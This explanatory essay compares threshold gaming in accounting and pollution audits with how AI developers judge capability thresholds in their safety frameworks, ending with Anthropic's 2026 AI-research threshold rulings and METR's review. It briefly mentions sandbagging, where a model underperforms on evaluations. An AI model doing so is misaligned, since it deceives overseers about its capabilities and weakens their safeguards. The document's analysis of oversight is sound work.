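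A company can cross a profit threshold by changing its estimates or its operations. It can raise its accruals, the part of earnings that rests on estimates, by assuming that more of its customers will pay their bills. It can also cut its advertising, in which case the profit it reports is real. Roychowdhury, in *Earnings management through real activities manipulation*, found evidence that companies reporting small profits had changed their operations to avoid a loss. Bunching just above the threshold therefore shows that companies care about it, but not that they misreported which side they were on.

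Durtschi and Easton argued in 2005 and 2009 that the bunching of earnings just above zero was mostly a product of research methods. Researchers usually divide earnings by a measure of company size, such as market value, to compare large and small companies. Durtschi and Easton blamed this division and the choice of which companies to include, and the gap below zero vanished when they changed both.

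Burgstahler and Chuk replied that the new methods were too weak to detect the gap. Durtschi and Easton had sorted earnings into bands of the same dollar width for companies of every size. In Burgstahler and Chuk's data for 1990 to 2009, the median market value was $7.5 million in the smallest quarter of companies and nearly $2 billion in the largest. A band that suits small companies is far too narrow for large ones, which can shift their earnings by much more. When Burgstahler and Chuk set the width in proportion to company size, the gap reappeared in undivided earnings for the larger three quarters of companies. The evidence for the smallest quarter was inconclusive.

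The gap later disappeared in the United States. *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared* (Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson, 2015) dates this to soon after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which put the auditors of public companies under outside supervision. If research methods alone had created the gap, it should have persisted after the law changed.

The law may not have closed the gap. Chardonnens, Fiechter and Wallmeier (2022), in *The disappearance of the zero-earnings discontinuity*, point to the dotcom boom, when many newly listed companies had no revenue but very high market values. A loss divided by such a high value looks small, so these companies could have filled the gap even if others behaved as before. The European Union adopted its own audit rules in 2006, but Chardonnens and Wallmeier (2024) found that the European gap persisted.

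Accounting researchers still disagree about how much of this evidence reflects deliberate earnings management. *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management* (Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek, 2025) describes an objection by Ray Ball, who doubts that academics can detect distortions that auditors with far better information apparently miss. In a survey of nearly 170 finance chiefs reported by Compliance Week, more than 99 per cent agreed that at least some companies use discretion in the accounting rules to misrepresent their performance.

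Gerakos and colleagues looked for a different trace, in later earnings. A company that understates its bad debts by $10 this year must report $10 less profit next year, when the customers fail to pay. They compared companies that exactly met analysts' fourth-quarter forecasts, or beat them by one cent a share, with companies that missed by one or two cents. Earnings at the companies that met or just beat the forecasts held up less well afterwards because their accrual expenses rose, as one would expect if some of them had borrowed from later profits to meet the forecast.

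### Pollution readings just under the limit

These disputes are hard to settle because outsiders can't look up what a company "really" earned, but they can measure pollution a second time. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure emissions during three visits a year and report to the regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, mostly textile factories. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.

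The legal limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the existing system, auditors reported 73 per cent of plants at between 75 and 100 per cent of that limit, but the engineers found only 19 per cent in that range. Auditors reported 7 per cent of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59 per cent.

If the engineers' readings were right, auditors passed at least 88 per cent of the plants that were over the limit. In the promise game, this means q was at least 0.88, so a good report revealed very little.

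The engineers did not find the same cluster of readings, which is evidence that the auditors were lying. Bunching alone would not have proved this, because plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit at a level that most plants could barely meet. In either case the engineers would have found the cluster too.

Some false readings did not help the plants. The engineers found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so auditors had apparently raised some clean plants' readings to just under the limit. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reporting narrow compliance was cheaper than measuring and documenting a very low reading. Plants that disclosed a price paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so auditors probably skipped many measurements. The bunching seems to reflect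 carelessness as well as favours to clients.

The system already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. But plants chose and paid their auditors, so an auditor could win business by gaining a reputation for leniency.

Duflo and colleagues changed the arrangement for a random half of the plants, assigning each an auditor and paying the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers rechecked a random 20 per cent of readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closest to the engineers'. The table shows the share of particle readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

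| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings | Engineers' readings |
|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reporting but did not end it. Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system reported compliance about 29 percentage points more often than the engineers did. The reform removed about four fifths of that difference. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants the researchers had assigned them to. The improvement therefore can't have come only from more honest auditors joining the scheme.

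Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that figure, and limiting their influence reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed.

The way the regulator enforced the limit probably explains this. When its own inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent. Accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour only at plants that had reason to expect serious penalties.

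The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the reformed group got them all. But reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, auditors could have kept the higher fee and gone on inventing readings, and leniency would still have brought them repeat business if they hadn't been randomly assigned. The study lasted only two years, and over a longer period the engineers might have begun to collude with the auditors.

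### Errors, irregularities and what investors do about them

An auditor whose reading is wrong can always blame the equipment. Similarly, a company that issues a restatement, which corrects accounts it has already published, can tell investors that the original figures were an honest mistake. *The importance of distinguishing errors from irregularities in restatement research* (Leone, Hennes and Miller, 2008) sorted restatements into honest errors and irregularities, which were deliberate misstatements.

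The market reaction to the announcement averaged −14 per cent for irregularities and −2 per cent for errors. Hennes and two co-authors also checked their classification against fraud-related class actions, which followed most of the irregularities but only one error.

Some of the larger fall may reflect legal costs or bigger corrections to profits, so it doesn't measure lost trust alone. The strength of investors' response to a company's later earnings reports is a more direct measure. CPA Practice Advisor (2014) described a study which found that this response stayed weaker for 11 quarters after a company corrected an irregularity, because investors had become less willing to believe its figures.

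Investors therefore punish misstatements heavily when they can see intent. Like many players in the repeated games, they mostly forgive apparent accidents. A manager who can pass off a deliberate misstatement as an error may avoid most of the fall in the share price. Some of the cases classed as errors may have been deliberate, because researchers can classify a case only by the evidence that came out.

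Investors can better judge whether a company's mistakes were honest after several corrections than after one. If they were honest, some should have understated its profits. This test is imperfect because auditors may look harder for some kinds of mistake than for others, but a long series of errors that all overstated profits would be hard to attribute to chance.

### Precise rules and the ways around them

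Exact rules are a possible remedy if vague standards let companies pick the convenient answer. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) collected evidence on how managers respond to vague standards and exact rules in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*. They asked 253 auditors at one of the five largest accounting firms to describe clients who they believed were trying to manage earnings. The auditors recalled 515 attempts and had required changes to 44 per cent of them. They let some of the others stand because they lacked convincing evidence that the client was wrong.

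Managers were more likely to attempt earnings management by structuring transactions around the rule when standards were precise, and without such structuring when standards were imprecise. Auditors were less likely to correct attempts that fit this pattern.

Suppose a lease counts as debt once the payments reach 90 per cent of the asset's value. A company that wants to report less debt can arrange a lease at 89 per cent. Its accounts are accurate, and the auditor has no obvious ground for objecting, although the company owes almost as much as one that has to report the debt. Under a vaguer standard, such as whether the lease amounts to a purchase, the auditor could object to the 89 per cent lease, but the company could also argue that a lease at 95 per cent wasn't a purchase.

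Leases written this way would bunch below 90 per cent, just as the pollution readings bunched below the legal limit. The one-sidedness test would detect both patterns but would not show which came from false reports and which from real arrangements. Measuring again exposed the false readings in Gujarat, but measuring the lease again would only confirm that it was at 89 per cent.

Gujarat's limits were exact numbers, but auditors still reported false readings because hardly anyone checked them. A precise limit makes a false report provable only if someone else takes the measurement. Nelson's review of experiments and surveys, *Behavioral Evidence on the Effects of Principles- and Rules-Based Standards*, describes a trade-off in which exact thresholds make a standard clearer and can restrain aggressive reporting, but leave less room for judgment. An exact rule therefore seems best suited to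 cases where outsiders can check the facts and the company can't easily change them.

Auditors' own interests may matter under either kind of standard. Nelson and colleagues found that auditors were more likely to require changes from small clients than from large ones. Auditors may have been reluctant to risk losing the higher fees that large clients pay, though large companies may also have had better arguments.

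The survey also shows a weakness in the one-sidedness test. Managers more often tried to raise the current year's profit, but some tried to lower it, especially when standards were imprecise. A company having a good year may want to save some of its profit for a worse year. Its misjudgments would then fall on both sides over time and could look like honest error, so an outsider needs to know which answer suited the company each time.

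## Where judgment enters a capability threshold

An AI developer will usually find it convenient to conclude that a model has not reached a capability threshold, because reaching one can mean expensive safeguards or delay. How easily the developer could defend that conclusion depends on the wording of its safety framework.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a year older. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising it in August 2026, but OpenAI's 1 September announcement, *Path to Astra*, still relied on the existing framework's thresholds.

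In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave less credit for a step that a company "may consider" than for one it promised to take. Anthropic came first with 34 per cent and Cohere last with 8, and the median was 18. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, and predate the current Anthropic and Google DeepMind versions. SaferAI had also helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

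### How each company defines a threshold

All three companies have thresholds for models that could speed up AI research itself.

| Company | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automation |
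| OpenAI ("Critical" level) | The model is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, "sustainably for several months" |
| Google DeepMind (two levels) | Use of the model has led to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates"; at the other level, the model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

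Anthropic defines the doubling relative to both the rate of progress it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three model generations. But it names no index for measuring progress, and nobody can observe how fast its models would have improved without AI. Anthropic must also judge whether it is "plausible" that automation explains much of the doubling, and whether the trend "seems likely" to bring still faster progress.

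Critics call OpenAI's threshold hardly falsifiable. OpenAI gives one example of a generation, the step from its o1 model to o3, and a step of that size would have to take about four weeks to meet the threshold. OpenAI doesn't specify how to tell whether two later models are equally far apart, how long "several months" is, or how to test for a superhuman research scientist.

Even with better definitions, progress would be hard to measure. The research group Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a threefold range for one of the field's best-measured trends, so OpenAI and a critic could look at the same models and disagree about whether progress had sped up fivefold. Measurement matters less in extreme cases, since a company that made a leap like the one from o1 to o3 every four weeks would plainly have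 crossed the threshold. But if "several months" means six, OpenAI could make two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace before the speed-up had lasted long enough to cross the threshold.

Thresholds for biological weapons depend on uplift, the extra ability that a model gives someone. Anthropic asks whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, OpenAI whether it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", and Google DeepMind whether it provides uplift "in reference scenarios". None of them states how much help crosses the threshold. OpenAI does measure help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Without a fixed baseline, a developer could argue that each new model adds little to the last one.

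### Which tests count and how hard evaluators push

A model's test score depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into getting the model's best performance. They can give it tools, more time to reason and several attempts. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the evaluators didn't try hard enough.

Anthropic used to specify more about its testing in advance. Its first policy, from 2023, set figures such as 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation and a sixfold safety buffer below the threshold. The company dropped these details in 2024 because its best tests changed often and fixed methods could become outdated. In the current policy, Anthropic writes that it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

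Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds set to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability level. If a model triggers an alert but the company judges that the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include "updating the alert threshold". This makes sense if the original alert was too sensitive, but an outsider who sees the threshold move can't easily tell whether that was the reason or whether the company suppressed a valid warning.

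The company also decides whether a new version of a model needs a full assessment. It requires one only if the version has meaningfully better capabilities and the company believes these could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable.

The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the framework does not describe OpenAI's capability tests in detail. The framework describes elicitation much more fully, and Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90 per cent on that criterion, the highest score of the twelve. OpenAI also plans for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. It would either find a way to overcome the problem or assume "a conservative upper bound" on what the model can do.

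### What evidence rules a capability in or out

After applying its own thresholds for more than two years, Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that they had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, but the company could not establish whether they had passed it.

Its example was biology, where Anthropic's models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those results did not show that the risk was high either, since a model can answer questions about biology without being able to guide a novice through making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they finish.

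Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity". It reports that it applied the safeguards in such cases as a precaution. But its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking governments and other companies to act.

When the evidence is this unclear, the outcome depends on what the company must prove. If it must add safeguards unless it can rule a capability out, it has to add them when in doubt. If it must add them only after showing that a model crossed the threshold, it can carry on as before.

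The frameworks are inconsistent about how sure a developer must be that a model has or hasn't crossed a threshold. From 2024, Anthropic required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from its thresholds. Its current policy requires it to discuss "whether we believe we've crossed relevant thresholds", but doesn't state how sure it must be. Google DeepMind's lower-level threshold for stealth applies if the company "cannot rule out" a model seriously undermining human control, but its biological threshold applies to a model that "provides" uplift. It also acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". OpenAI first announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its model Astra, then concluded in September 2026 that Astra had them.

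### Who decides

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make "the ultimate determination" about whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The assessment needs approval from both bodies only when the decision to proceed relies heavily on a comparison with the risks other developers' models already pose.

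OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee can reverse their decision. Stelling and colleagues note that the leaders can also decide without the group.

Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function". Stelling and colleagues found that an earlier version had named three internal councils.

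A threshold decision can also determine whether outsiders check the company's work. Anthropic must obtain an external review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that the company itself has ruled to be past its AI research threshold, and if the officer, chief executive, board or trust judges that the public version leaves out important information. If the company rules that no model has crossed the threshold, it doesn't have to obtain a review, although the trust can still ask for one. Anthropic also commissions an outside check roughly once a year, but this covers whether it followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right.

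Most companies describe even less oversight. In the SaferAI assessment, the median score for having an executive responsible for risk was 0, and only Anthropic clearly had such an executive. Seven of the twelve companies scored 0 on internal audit, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25 per cent on having a board committee that oversees risk. Some companies may have stronger checks than they publish, but outsiders can't rely on unpublished checks.

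### What must follow, and the end of Anthropic's pause commitment

OpenAI makes the firmest promise of the three. If a model reaches a Critical threshold, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself and had not yet written it when it published the framework. The length of any halt therefore depends on how quickly OpenAI can write a standard it considers good enough.

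Google DeepMind may release a model that has reached a dangerous level once it judges the remaining risk "acceptable". It recommends a level of security for each threshold, but it can "otherwise assess that the level of security applied is adequate". Stelling and colleagues found similar discretion in most frameworks, where companies typically say that they "may" pause or will act "as appropriate".

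Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the company couldn't build those safeguards in time.

The February 2026 revision removed that unilateral commitment. When a model reaches the AI research threshold, Anthropic still promises security research, detailed records of AI development, alignment tests and public reports. But it now recommends a "strong argument" that the model is safe as a standard for the whole industry, and does not promise to follow that standard alone. It promises to delay such a model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments and it has not yet matched them.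 In other cases it "would strongly consider" a pause.

Anthropic's reasons were that ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and no company could meet some of the later requirements alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic also argued that if it paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

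In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report another reason. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. In the promise game, avoiding those measures is a large gain from breaking the promise. Anthropic reduced that gain by promising less, which makes an honest ruling less burdensome but also means that the ruling requires less of the company.

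Williams and Freund worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, doing so would have hurt its reputation more, and a pause would have been a credible warning to governments. If the company instead reported a high risk and went ahead, it would attract less attention. They also describe a loss of trust among people who had thought the promise was binding. A footnote had allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones, but the company did little to correct the impression that it was bound to pause.

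They still came to see the revision more favourably, because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause and they prefer an honest account of its limits to a promise it would not keep. Anthropic changed the policy before it reached the levels where it expected these difficulties, so outsiders never learned whether it would have paused. Its earlier record is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a promise that had become very hard to keep.

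### When the threshold or the response can change

The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the AI research threshold at a model that could "compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, rewriting this threshold in April and again in July. In July it clarified that the threshold does not apply if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Its reason was that it wanted to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, which had "proven difficult to operationalize".

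In May, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. The February wording covered help with weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. The current wording also includes weapons whose effects could be comparable to the pandemic's, but it sets a more specific requirement, that the model be able to substitute for rare experts.

The board must approve these changes, and Anthropic publishes a list of them, so readers can at least see what changed and judge the reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened parts of their frameworks without a clear justification. For example, Google DeepMind once illustrated a substantial acceleration in AI progress as twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. It later removed the number and the dates, and the current version still omits them.

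A company may also change its response because of what its competitors do. Google DeepMind can consider the safeguards on other public models when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. OpenAI can lower its requirements if another developer releases a comparable model without comparable safeguards. It must first announce the change and judge that the overall risk would not rise meaningfully, and it must remain more protective than that developer. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a dangerous scenario.

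A good argument for such clauses is that one company can do little good by withholding a dangerous ability that is already freely available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also warns that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage. But Stelling and colleagues point out that if companies measure themselves against one another, one company's lower standards can lower everyone's. The clauses also require each company to judge rivals it knows less well than itself. Anthropic expects that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to tell whether its own competitor clauses apply.

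### What better tests could settle, and what better drafting could

Some of this ambiguity comes from the limits of current evaluation methods. Companies could remove the rest by writing more precisely.

| Matter in dispute | What evaluators can't yet settle | What drafting could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of AI research | How fast progress would have been without AI | The index, the baseline years and the number of months |
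| Help with biological weapons | Whether success in tests carries over to a real laboratory | How much help counts, and compared with what |
| A low test score | Whether the model could have done better | The least effort that evaluators must make |
| Evidence near the threshold | Which side the model is on | Which ruling applies when there is doubt |
| Release after crossing | Whether safeguards would stop a determined attacker | Who decides, and how much risk they may accept |

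Stelling and colleagues calculated what a framework would score if it combined the best text that any of the twelve companies had written on each criterion, which gives a rough indication of how much companies could already improve. It would score 75 per cent on governance, compared with a median of 20, but only 28 on analysing and evaluating risk, compared with a median of 17. They suggest that good methods of governance exist but few companies adopt them, whereas good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. The low score for risk analysis could also mean that no company has tried very hard.

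Defining a threshold precisely has drawbacks. Anthropic gave up predefined tests partly because they could miss new dangers or trigger safeguards too early. A company could also design a model or a test programme to stay just below an exact number, as companies did with leases. And because measurements of AI progress are so uncertain, a precise figure may only shift the dispute from what a word means to how large the measurement error is.

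A rule for doubtful cases avoids some of these problems, because a company can write one without knowing how to resolve the doubt. The company could promise to apply the safeguards whenever it can't rule out a capability. Its evaluators would still have to judge what counts as ruling out a capability, but an inconclusive result would no longer justify doing nothing.

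## How Anthropic judged its AI research threshold in 2026

When an AI developer rules on a capability threshold, outsiders usually see the conclusion and a selection of the evidence. Anthropic made three such rulings on AI research in 2026, and the evaluator METR saw some of the private evidence around each. Unlike the engineers in Gujarat, METR couldn't repeat the measurements, but it could check the company's reasoning. Even in its longest investigation, METR worked from records and interviews. It did not try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

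### What counts as doubled progress

The close question in 2026 was whether Anthropic had met the "dramatic acceleration" part of its threshold. This part requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" progress at double the earlier rate, with automation as a plausible cause.

Doubled progress means one year brings as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. Anthropic gives the example of a baseline year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, so the rate has doubled if a single year brings about that much.

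This is different from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the research effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. In informal polls in October, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR estimated that the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

The word "expect" lets Anthropic act early, which matters because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them is finished. But the policy sets no deadline for the expected doubling and no minimum level of confidence for the forecast. While progress is speeding up, Anthropic could therefore defend either declaring the threshold met before it had measured a doubling or waiting.

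### February: a survey of 16 employees

On 10 February, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, which was then the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It wrote that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In its February risk report, it used the same evidence to argue that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research.

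METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* describes that evidence. Opus 4.6 did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer show its limits, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

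Sixteen people who each put the chance at 40 per cent would have ticked the same box as sixteen who each put it at 1 per cent. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that "none of the participants" believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, although one of the five had never answered the question directly. METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

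Anthropic followed up only with the five employees whose answers implied a higher risk. If some employees had misread the question, and their mistakes were as likely to lower an answer as to raise it, this would correct the mistakes that made the model look capable and leave the opposite mistakes in place. METR also thought that people might feel more pressure to imply a low risk in a conversation than in a survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the five hard, though it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

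The survey's wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. Staff read at the start that the survey was a main input on "ruling out or in" a higher safety level, and the table with the crucial question was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR was also sceptical that people can accurately judge AI's effect on programmers, because of its earlier trials of such effects.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research and people had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. Without that outside evidence, METR would probably have disagreed. The survey was like a signal with p and q close together, because it could easily have been reassuring even if the model had been near the threshold.

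METR also objected that ruling out full automation was not enough. If AI systems ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research, progress could still speed up dramatically. The survey did not test for this possibility, which became the main question later in the year.

A critic could say that Anthropic wrote a survey that made the convenient answer easy to give, then questioned only the people who gave the inconvenient one. A more charitable explanation is that the company had run out of useful tests and asked the people who knew the model best. Anthropic disclosed that five people had first answered differently and gave METR the survey questions, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the misreported result. This openness is evidence against deliberate deception, but weaker evidence against the kind of sincere, self-serving judgment seen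 in laboratory experiments.

### August: a speed-up just below two

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported. The public version of the report estimated that this had sped up research by less than a factor of two.

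Anthropic was less sure in the private version. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and that the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. If baseline progress is ninefold a year, as in the policy's example, a speed-up of 1.97 gives a 76-fold gain in a year, compared with 81-fold for a speed-up of two, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell those apart.

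In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed what it calls Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not.

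The ruling itself was therefore defensible. Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, though it believed its models had become a key reason the faster trends were continuing. Under the policy, automation need only be a "plausible" explanation for much of the doubling, so this doubt about the cause would not by itself have ruled out a crossing of the threshold.

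The word "expect" is harder to apply. Anthropic's leading indicator was at 1.97 and its models were helping to sustain the faster trend, so it had some reason to expect a doubling soon. It relied on its expectations in November, and could perhaps have done so in August. But it thought its estimate was probably too high, and a fast trend can continue at the same pace without reaching two.

The public wording is harder to defend than the ruling. A reader told only that the speed-up was below two couldn't know whether Anthropic meant 1.2 or 1.97. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The rounding also favoured Anthropic, because ruling that a model had crossed the threshold would have required an external review if the company had significantly redacted the report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have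 requested a review anyway, but Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not.

METR reviewed the report because Anthropic chose to give it access. METR published its findings on 5 November, twelve weeks after the public version appeared. Until then, outsiders could not have known how close the decision had been.

However, Anthropic wrote down its doubts in a document that it gave to an outside evaluator, and its own policy requires it to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. A company intent on hiding that it had crossed the threshold would be unlikely to do either. The Next Web also reports that Anthropic used the same report to downgrade the safety verdict it had given itself in February. The evidence is consistent with Anthropic having been more candid with its reviewer than with the public.

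### November: METR's estimate and the evidence it could not show

METR was at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR published the results on the same day as its review of the August report.

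Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers tasks with clear goals and results that evaluators can grade. The benchmark evidence came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
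|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Index scores, main analysis | 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Index scores, other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Index scores, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

The threshold lies inside nearly all of these ranges, so the benchmark scores alone could not show whether Anthropic had crossed it. The confidence interval also covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and Brinsa reports that most of the other methods fitted the data about equally well. In the policy's ninefold example, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 corresponds to a gain of between 17-fold and 729-fold in a year.

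METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

Part of the uncertainty depended on which models METR counted. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The scores of unreleased models make that argument hard to defend, but outsiders normally don't see them.

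METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own recent past, whereas the policy compares it with progress made without significant help from AI. If AI was already helping in 2024 and 2025, the policy's baseline would be lower than METR's, and a doubling would be easier to reach under the policy. But if Anthropic was unusually slow in those years, METR's comparison would overstate the later speed-up.

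METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up by October 2026, though it was very unsure of the figure. It was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause. Even a much lower share would make it "plausible" that automation explained a substantial part of any doubling.

Readers can't check much of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered material including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information "could accelerate other AI developers".

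That reason is credible, because a rival could learn from such details which methods work. But the redactions keep readers from working out how early Anthropic's own data pointed to a doubling. Publishing everything might not have settled that question, since METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Despite the redactions, METR published a less flattering account than Anthropic had given in August.

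According to Brinsa, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He added that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was "hard to say exactly how much".

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but said colleagues did the investigation, was more definite. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Cotra compared the assessment with Anthropic's policy and concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

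### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, so it had to describe its risks to investors in a filing with the US securities regulator. It amended the filing twice in November, and Zinner compares the versions.

| Date | What Anthropic wrote |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
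| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time before |
| 9 November | Its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

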